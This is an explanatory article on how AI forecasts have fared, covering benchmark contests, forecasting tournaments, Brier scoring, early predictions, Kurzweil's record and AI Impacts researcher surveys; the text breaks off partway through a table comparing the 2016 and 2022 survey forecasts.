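# The Track Record of AI Forecasts and Why They Keep Being Revised

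## What is a forecast of AI for a given year, and how is it scored?

AI forecasting is predicting what artificial intelligence will be able to do, or what it will have changed in the world, by a stated date. People have done it since the 1950s. Today research institutes survey panels of experts monthly, online platforms collect predictions from the public, and policymakers consult the results when they plan.

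People often criticize AI forecasts either as hype, because the promised machines keep failing to arrive, or as far too cautious, because AI systems keep passing tests years earlier than expected. Both groups have evidence, because they have different forecasts in mind. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote that AI models are becoming impressive about as fast as people who expect advanced AI soon have predicted, but useful only about as fast as people who expect it late have predicted.

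A forecast is *too slow* if AI reached the level in question sooner than the forecaster expected, and *too fast* if AI reached it later or not at all. These terms are clearer than "pessimistic" and "optimistic", because someone who expects powerful AI soon may dread it.

Patel's line is only a good first approximation. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, so they underestimated the growth of revenue, which is a measure of use. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can repair real faults in software, expecting a top score of 88% when the best system reached 80.9%.

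Some of the confusion about AI forecasts arises because they predict different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND Corporation review that language models drafted and the human authors checked. It distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when products use it, and when it affects the economy. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

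### Five kinds of forecast

The easiest AI forecasts to check are those that predict a benchmark score by a given date. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems to compare them over time. In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group opened a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. On MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, the best system at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The best score by then was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

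Other forecasters give the probability that an event will happen by a certain date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* describes a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects at issue, and the rest were superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The organisers asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and the experts had given it 8.6%.

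A median arrival date is a forecast of when an event will happen. One person's median is the year by which she gives the event an even chance, while a group's median is the middle answer among its members. Published figures often combine the two, with each panellist naming her own even-chance year and the organiser reporting the middle one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, is 2050. They gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A forecaster who gives many intervals like this one, from 2039 to 2065, should find the right answer inside about half of them.

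The 2050 figure is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Headlines tend to omit this condition. Someone who held exactly these views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the unconditional chance would reach 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065.

Other forecasts are scenarios, which tell a story year by year. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the best known, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research, and capabilities then surge. A scenario is hard to score as a whole because it combines many claims. If a story has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of coming true, the whole story has about a 35% chance. It is therefore fairer to score each dated claim separately. Authors can also change their minds after publishing a scenario. Sarma and colleagues note that Kokotajlo later moved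 his own date from about 2027 to about 2030.

Most forecasts the public hears are less precise than these. In 2025, people often said it would be "the year of the agent", meaning an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought the claim was defensible for programming but otherwise at least premature. Nobody had specified what would make it true. The forecasting company FutureSearch observes that most of the famous people in AI make no specific predictions and seldom update the ones they do make. An informal forecast can still include a part that anyone could check. Patel, for example, expects AI models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue by 2030, which accountants can verify. He also expects the laboratories to have made significant progress by then on models that learn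 on the job, which is a matter of judgment.

### AGI, HLMI and the time horizon

People disagree about what AGI means, so a forecast of it is of little use unless it defines the term. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The event to forecast was that more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, so a vote decides the outcome rather than a measurement. Patel's threshold is the complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs, with no limit on cost.

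Surveys of AI researchers usually use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every task" seems to include physical work, so HLMI is harder to achieve than AGI as the Institute defines it. Yet half of the 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed expected HLMI by 2030, twenty years before the Institute's median expert expects AGI. Survey results can depend more on who answers than on how the question is worded, and the AI Digest, which ran this survey, found its respondents mainly through posts on X and a newsletter.

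The time horizon is a measurement made by the evaluator METR, whose *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take, using experts' estimates for tasks that lack reliable times. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the agent's chance of success at tasks of each length, measured by how long people take. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon, which is shorter, is defined the same way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measurement, put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's model o3 at around 110 minutes.

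A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people; the AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success is about even across two-hour tasks as a group, but not on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These figures are for software work. A METR researcher who helped develop the measure (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the AI must operate a computer by sight.

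The same author warns against treating the number as precise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### Resolution

Resolution is the decision, by criteria stated in advance, on the correct answer to a forecasting question. A forecast can't be scored until its question is resolved, and the score often depends on how that is done. The 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day Steinhardt's question closed. If it had come out a day later, the same forecast would have been scored against a different answer. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% as the 2025 result on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and later corrected it to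 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the error.

Some forecasts cannot be scored clearly. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' persuasion risk, but OpenAI removed that category in April 2025, so the question has no answer. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, had predicted that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. During the year she decided that the prediction had failed, but then found the matter more ambiguous than she had assumed.

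Cotra's review, *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), also illustrates that a forecast can be proved too slow earlier than it can be proved too fast. She made her predictions in mid-January, and by early March her forecast of the 50% time horizon already looked too slow. If it had been too fast, nobody could have been sure before the end of December. Likewise, a predicted arrival date of 2050 can prove too slow in any earlier year, but too fast only once 2050 has passed. Anyone who tallies open forecasts early will therefore tend to find a larger share of them too slow than the final count will show.

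In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan grants that there are good reasons for questions with clear yes-or-no answers, but objects that such questions become very narrow. He would rather compare whole worldviews, each with its own collection of indicators.

### The Brier score and calibration

For yes-or-no events the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Take each stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over all *N* questions:

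Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, because (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² both equal 0.25. If a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and two of them happen, her score depends on which two.

| Events that happen | Squared differences (10%, 50%, 90%) | Brier score | Score for 50% throughout |
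|---|---|---|---|
| The 50% and 90% events | 0.01, 0.25, 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| The 10% and 90% events | 0.81, 0.25, 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| The 10% and 50% events | 0.81, 0.25, 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

A confident forecast receives a small penalty when it is right and a large one when it is wrong. The rule also encourages honesty. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, her expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

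In a real example, the median respondent in the AI Digest survey gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's risk rating would rise for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The penalties are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% throughout. The median forecast on an abandoned fourth question, about persuasion, was 40%. A "no" would have lowered the average to 0.23, and a "yes" would have raised it to 0.28. Three or four questions are too few to support much of a conclusion.

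The Brier score also changes little between small probabilities. The experts gave the Olympiad medal almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, yet the penalties were 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters. Scores from different sets of questions can't be compared, because some questions are much easier than others.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. About 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. Someone who knows only that 30% of questions of a certain kind end in "yes", and answers 30% every time, is well calibrated but tells us nothing about any particular question. For numerical forecasts, the equivalent check is how often the result falls inside the stated interval. In Steinhardt's contest, the MATH result lay far out in the tail of the forecasters' combined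 distribution. The contest's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter on some questions, but Eli Lifland, who took part, thought it 90% likely that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

Measuring a forecaster's calibration requires many resolved questions. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI is a single event that has not happened. No one therefore has a calibration record on it, and a good record of predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to predicting AGI.

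### Single misses and runs of misses

A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance has not necessarily made a mistake if it happens. Over many such forecasts, one in ten of the events should happen, and a forecaster is badly calibrated if none do. A forecast is unreasonable if it ignored evidence available at the time, which the outcome alone cannot show. For example, the survey's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high, but Epoch's analyst reviewed the respondents' arguments for a high score, found them broadly sound, and acknowledged that the miss might be due to chance. A measurement can also be too imprecise to show that a forecast was wrong. METR's error bars are wide enough that a measurement of five hours is consistent with a forecast of four.

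Several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of poor forecasting than one miss, but weaker than their number suggests. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to the result that AI later reached on MATH, 7.2% to the result on MMLU (a set of multiple-choice exams), 20.1% to the result on QuALITY (a reading comprehension test), and 2.3% to the Olympiad gold. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of these figures, about 1 in 32,000, and the forecasts would have to be judged very poor. But they are not independent. Epoch AI found that models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others, perhaps because the scores reflect one underlying capability. If the outcomes were perfectly linked, the chance of all four would be that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The chance implied by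 the forecasts lies between these two figures. The superforecasters were wrong, but their error may have been closer to one large misjudgement about the general pace of AI than to four separate ones.

The same forecasters overestimated some other kinds of technological progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups in its tournament expected climate technology to advance faster than it did. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. Within AI, the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest somewhat overestimated progress on recognising deliberately distorted images. Forecasters can also share a cause of error. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so agreement between two groups of forecasters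 may count for much less than two independent opinions.

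## How did predictions made before 2012 turn out?

The best-known AI predictions from before 2012 are about when machines would become as intelligent as people. The predicted dates that have passed were too early, often by decades. In contrast, forecasters in 2021 underestimated how quickly scores on the MATH benchmark would rise.

Some famous quotations mean less than they seem to. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, read many of the originals in context for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and most of the early entries below rely on his work. The oldest prediction is Alan Turing's, about the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, summarise it as a 30% pass rate by 2000.

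| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | Machines pass as human in 30% of imitation games | 2000 | Too fast |
| Herbert Simon, 1957 talk (published with Allen Newell, 1958) | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Too fast: a computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| I. J. Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 | Too fast |
| Herbert Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Too fast |
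| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Too fast |
| *Life* magazine, 1970, quoting Minsky, who denied it | A machine with the general intelligence of an average human | 1973 to 1978 | Too fast |
| I. J. Good, 1970 | A machine far better than any person at all intellectual work | 1984 to 2004 | Too fast |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | 172 predictions about technology and society | 2009 | Independent graders: 30% or 42% at least weakly true |
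| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | 105 further predictions | 2019 | Independent graders: 24% at least weakly true |

### The famous quotations in context

Critics of AI hype often quote Simon's sentence about machines doing any work a man can do, usually from a 1965 book, though Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. Simon was distinguishing what machines would be able to do from what employers would use them for. He expected people to keep a comparative advantage in the jobs where machines would add the least compared with other work. His examples included operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving without a set procedure, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had anything like HLMI in mind. Even so, Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do was wrong as worded, because no machine in 1980 could do most of the work that people did.

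The *Life* quotation is much less reliable. The journalist Brad Darrach reported that Minsky, a founder of the field, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation made up. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, complained that many of its direct quotes were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey, a robot that could barely get along a straight corridor, could explore the Moon for months by itself. Minsky recalled in the 1990s that he had expected an intelligent system in four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that range before 1981. Minsky's 1967 statement is better evidence of his optimism because he published it himself.

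The mathematician and cryptologist Good kept revising his date. In 1959 he guessed 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, provided it happened within a century at all. In 1962 he named 1978, and in 1970 he named 1994, give or take ten years. His central estimates were therefore 20, 16 and 24 years ahead.

### What the rest of the field expected

Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to publish a date, so the quotations come disproportionately from enthusiasts. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the 1956 Dartmouth conference where AI research began, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a 1961 panel, Minsky offered to bet that an existing computer could in time learn to read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and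 whether he would live to see it.

The best evidence on ordinary researchers is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, which Michie (1973) reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. About 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer than 50. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet proved wrong. The 20-to-50-year period ended in 2022, and few people would say that such a computer existed by then, which leaves only the 42% who gave the most cautious answer available.

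*Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, by the research project AI Impacts, compares this 1972 poll with ten surveys from 2005 onwards. The poll's median answer, fifty years, was the third most distant of the eleven. That median is rough, because respondents apparently had no option between 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that Michie explained little about the method, and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Still, the poll covers far more people than the handful of early quotations, and it contradicts the common belief that the whole field expected human-level AI within a couple of decades.

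### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala tested the common joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. They used 257 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, that two researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If the author gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if the author gave a year by which human-level AI had an even chance of arriving, he used that year.

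Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of the 95 predictions clustered between 16 and 25 years ahead. The joke that AI is always twenty years away therefore has some basis, but almost two thirds of the predictions lay outside that cluster, and experts' dates often differed by fifty years. A popular explanation for the cluster is that predictors choose a date about twenty years away because it makes their work seem important but falls too late to embarrass them during their career. The cluster is consistent with that motive but doesn't establish it, and AI Impacts considers the evidence for it weak.

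Armstrong and Sotala also tested the claim that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. For 55 predictions, they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so they rejected the law. If the law were true, older people would also tend to give nearer dates. But a later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a person's age and the number of years until their predicted date. These results show that the dates do not follow life expectancy, but they don't show how many people expected to live to see AI.

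The paper's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, came from a misread spreadsheet column. Armstrong and Sotala reported that 34% of the experts' dates and 39% of the non-experts' fell in the cluster. They had expected a similar result, because experts do best at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and nobody gets feedback on predictions about a machine that does not exist. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. Armstrong and Sotala had read it as recording whether the predictor was an expert. Good, Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

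Armstrong then grouped the predictions by the predictor's field. Dates 10 to 25 years ahead made up 54% of predictions by researchers who work specifically on general AI, 47% of those by futurists, 27% of those by other AI researchers, and 13% of those by everyone else. The samples are small, but the pattern suggests that the field's apparent habit of predicting dates in this range is strongest among those most committed to the idea of AGI.

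AI Impacts found the same division after cleaning the data. It removed duplicates, survey summaries, and repeat predictions made by the same person less than ten years apart, and added some missing ones, which left 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who volunteered a date in public also tended to name one about a decade earlier than similar people did when surveyed. This fits the suspicion that people with exciting views are more likely to announce them.

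The oldest predictions may have been unusually hasty. All six from before 1980 fell below the dataset's median of 30 years ahead. If they came from the same distribution as the rest, the chance of that would be one half to the sixth power, or 1.6%. But the 1972 poll, which included about ten times as many people, is evidence against this. Predictions from before and after 2000 look much alike.

Armstrong and Sotala had drawn a gloomier conclusion from the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. These had a similar spread of timelines to the whole set, so they inferred that recent predictions probably shared the old errors. AI Impacts objects that failed predictions are a biased sample, because those with short timelines fail first. If equal numbers of people in 1980, 1990 and 2000 predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years, and it had not arrived by the end of 2010, then all the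 1980 predictions would have failed, along with two thirds of those from 1990 and one third of those from 2000. Ten-year predictions would make up half of the failures but only a third of the total. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines than the whole set even if people's forecasting habits have not changed, so a close match between the two suggests, if anything, that newer predictions differ from older ones.

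The collection is also weak evidence for what people have "always" predicted. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the cleaned set came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Only three of the predictions were made between 1971 and 1992. Companies invested heavily in AI during the 1980s, but mainly in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on a narrow task, and few people published dates for anything more general. A predicted date that keeps receding also doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly, because under some sensible probability distributions the expected wait stays the same after years have passed without AI.

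### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Unlike most futurists, the inventor Ray Kurzweil has published many specific, dated predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019, covering computers, communications, medicine, roads and war as well as AI. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the 2009 material into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Among nine volunteers he recruited directly, 42% of grades were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. In a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, the figures were 30% and 57%.

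Kurzweil rated his own accuracy far higher, counting 102 of 108 predictions correct in one assessment and 127 of 147, or 86%, in another. Luu's *futurist predictions* quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis calling the 86% a "stunning" accuracy rate. That count includes 12 predictions that Diamandis describes as "essentially correct", meaning they were off by a year or two.

The score also depends on how a grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first prediction false and the second true, so the safe prediction counted as much as the ambitious one. Armstrong considered even 30% much better than chance for predictions this specific, but nobody has established what an ordinary well-informed person would have scored with predictions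 made in 1999.

The predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's summary, *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, reports that a new group of 34 volunteers judged 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false, and 52% false. Kurzweil wrongly expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so lifelike that people could mistake a caller for someone in the room. Other misses depended more on people's preferences than on the technology. He expected most meetings to take place remotely by 2019, and the technology existed, but most people did not choose to use it that way until the pandemic of 2020.

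### Wrong dates and wrong ideas of the task

Simon predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Many early researchers also made the more serious mistake of believing that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intelligence and could apply the same principles elsewhere. The computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could only play chess. Someone who shared the researchers' belief and predicted the 1997 date exactly would still have wrongly expected general intelligence that year.

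Michie had explained by 1973 why people misjudge which tasks are hard. He argued that everyone is a grandmaster at finding their way around and handling objects because they have practised all their life, so these skills feel simple. He thought a trip to the tobacconist was much harder for a machine than the Apollo flight to the Moon. A few equations described everything the Apollo computer had to handle, but a machine going to the shop might find the stairs blocked, the door locked or the weather wet.

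Early work on machine translation failed for a similar reason. In 1966 an American committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text or was about to, and the US government cancelled funding for the research. Michie blamed the failure on the assumption that a program could translate without understanding the subject. In one of his examples, city councilmen refused some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated revolution. A translator may need to know who "they" refers to in each case, and can work that out only by knowing something about politics.

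Forecasts based on computing power can contain the same mistake. All three predictions made between 1971 and 1992 extended the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate for the human brain. Armstrong and Sotala argue that this works only if building AI needs no new ideas, and that forecasters often leave that step out of their argument. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though unlikely, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, needed only more memory to match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. By 2016 an ordinary smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than the 704, but nobody knew how to give it that intelligence.

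## What have surveyed AI researchers predicted, and were their nearer dates right?

Surveys are a better guide to what the field expects than the dates people volunteer in public, as long as enough invitees reply.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an influential early survey in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people, including participants in AI conferences, members of a Greek association of AI researchers and the 100 most-cited authors in the field, and 170 replied. Since 2016 the main source has been a series of four surveys of researchers who publish at leading venues, led by Katja Grace at AI Impacts. She invited authors from two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and from five conferences and a journal in 2023 and 2024. The latest survey ran in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

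| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 (easier definition) | Not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

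The first row isn't comparable with the others because Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a lower standard than HLMI as AI Impacts defines it. The later date in 2016 therefore doesn't show that researchers had become more cautious. The surveys also sampled different mixes of people, and the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's sample gave a median of 2050, ten years later than the whole group.

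Sources disagree slightly about two of the AI Impacts dates. For the 2016 survey, some give 2056 instead of 2061. The earlier date uses only respondents who named a year for an even chance of HLMI, whose median answer was 40 years away. AI Impacts' headline figure of 45 years also includes people who answered a differently worded question. For the 2022 survey, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 survey, describes its date of 2047 as 13 years earlier than the previous one, which implies 2060.

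Researchers have put HLMI fewer years away in each successive AI Impacts survey, from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in December 2024. If they had kept it 45 years away, their predicted date would have moved from 2061 to about 2069. Most of the change came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts also recruited from four more venues in the 2023 survey, so the two samples are not strictly comparable.

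As the response rate has fallen, the researchers who reply may not be typical of those invited. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method, Grace argues that 15% is normal or high for a survey of this kind. A review of 199 online surveys found a median rate of 26%, but based on it she expected only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. She kept the topic vague in the invitation, paid respondents and sent many reminders, which should make the replies less skewed towards people with strong views about AI. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 survey, Portfolio reports, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. If those researchers expect faster progress than academics do, the published date is later than the field as a whole would predict.

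### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimate when HLMI will be feasible, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate the date of "full automation of labor," when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than humans can. Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation should come no later than HLMI. But in 2016 respondents put it 77 years later than HLMI, and in December 2024 they put it 56 years later.

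AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so differences between the two groups cannot explain such a large gap. The organisers don't know the cause, though they suspect that the definitions and phrasing contribute. The question about full automation comes after a list of particular occupations, which may lead people to think of jobs that are hard to automate. Scott Alexander offers a simpler explanation in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). Many respondents had built a computer vision program or helped robot arms to assemble cars, and may never have thought about human-level AI in these terms. People without a settled opinion make one up when asked, and small changes in wording can then produce very different answers.

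Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half the respondents name the year by which an event has a given probability, and the other half give the probability that it will happen by a given year. In 2016 the first group's median answer was that HLMI had an even chance of arriving within 40 years. The second group's median probability for the same period was 30%, not the 50% that would have matched. For a song good enough for the American top forty, the first group's median was an even chance within ten years, while the second group's median probability for ten years was 27.5%.

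Grace's team described this as a consistent pattern, with later forecasts whenever people gave a probability. Patrick Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked ten of the narrower tasks and found this pattern in only five. Three had the same forecast under both wordings, and two had an earlier forecast when people gave a probability.

A headline such as "researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" therefore reports the answer to one of two similar questions and omits the much later answer to the other. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers and giving a range. In the 2023 data, respondents thought it 20% likely that machines would be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and 80% likely by 2103. That range spans 55 years, and the same answers imply a 40%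 chance that the right date lies outside it.

AI Impacts has kept its survey questions almost identical, so changes in the predicted dates are more informative than any single date. But between 2016 and 2022, the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved slightly earlier, while the date for full automation moved 26 years later. Both have since moved much earlier, which is better evidence of a real change of opinion than a change in the HLMI date alone would be.

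### How the 2016 panel did on 32 narrow tasks

Nobody can score the HLMI dates yet, but in 2016 AI Impacts also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, winning at poker and writing a high-school essay. For each task, respondents estimated how many years it would be until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

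Levermore scored the median answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because he could observe only what laboratories had published, not what they were capable of, he allowed a year for a feasible task to be carried out. He counted a task as feasible within five and a half years if an AI system had publicly done it by the time he wrote. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks met this test, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. He estimated from the panel's probabilities that it had expected about nine.

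To calculate a Brier score, he rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that the panel had given. If respondents gave a task a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten, he treated their forecast for five and a half years as 10%. He also rounded anything lower up to 10%. His results come down to three groups:

| Probability after rounding | Tasks | Tasks done | Share done | Sum of squared differences |
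|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 25% | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 43% | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.01 |

In Levermore's published table of forecasts and judgements, the squared differences add up to 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives a Brier score of 0.21. Another copy of his post gives 0.19.

The panel's score of 0.21 is slightly better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% throughout. Someone who knew that AI would achieve 10 of the 32 tasks, but not which ones, could also have scored 0.21 by giving every task a 31% chance. The panel did not have that knowledge, and the rounding made its forecasts look worse than they were. Still, the result is stronger evidence that the panel was right about the overall pace than that it knew which tasks would come first.

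When Levermore made all the panel's waiting times 1.5 times longer, the score worsened to about 0.27, and when he made them 1.5 times shorter, it worsened to 0.29. On this evidence, the panel had no clear bias towards dates that were too early or too late. He also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random and got 0.31, which suggests that the panel had some idea of the order. But he reports only one shuffle, and another might have scored differently.

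AI wrote text and code sooner than the panel expected, but progress in games and physical work was slower than it expected. The four tasks that the panel thought at least 50% likely but that AI had not achieved were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry.

Judgements about single tasks can change the result. Levermore decided that AI could not yet write a high-school essay that would earn high marks, while Alexander counted the essay as achieved in 2023. If Levermore had agreed, the penalty for the panel's rounded 10% forecast on that task would have been 0.81 instead of 0.01, and the panel's overall score would have risen from 0.21 to 0.24. Judgements about the seven tasks at 50% cannot change the score, because the penalty for each is 0.25 either way.

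### The same tasks in the 2022 survey

Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts more simply, by comparing the panel's 50% year for each task with the year AI achieved it. He found that six dates were too early and six too late, and called the panel's overall view of progress "just right". AI missed the panel's 90% date on only one task, beating the best human players at Angry Birds.

AI Impacts asked about the same tasks again in the summer of 2022, and this time the forecasts were much worse. By Alexander's count, AI achieved nine of the tasks, all sooner than the 2022 panel expected. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon.

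| Task | 50% year, 2016 panel | 50% year, 2022 panel | Achieved, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as one for sorting | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
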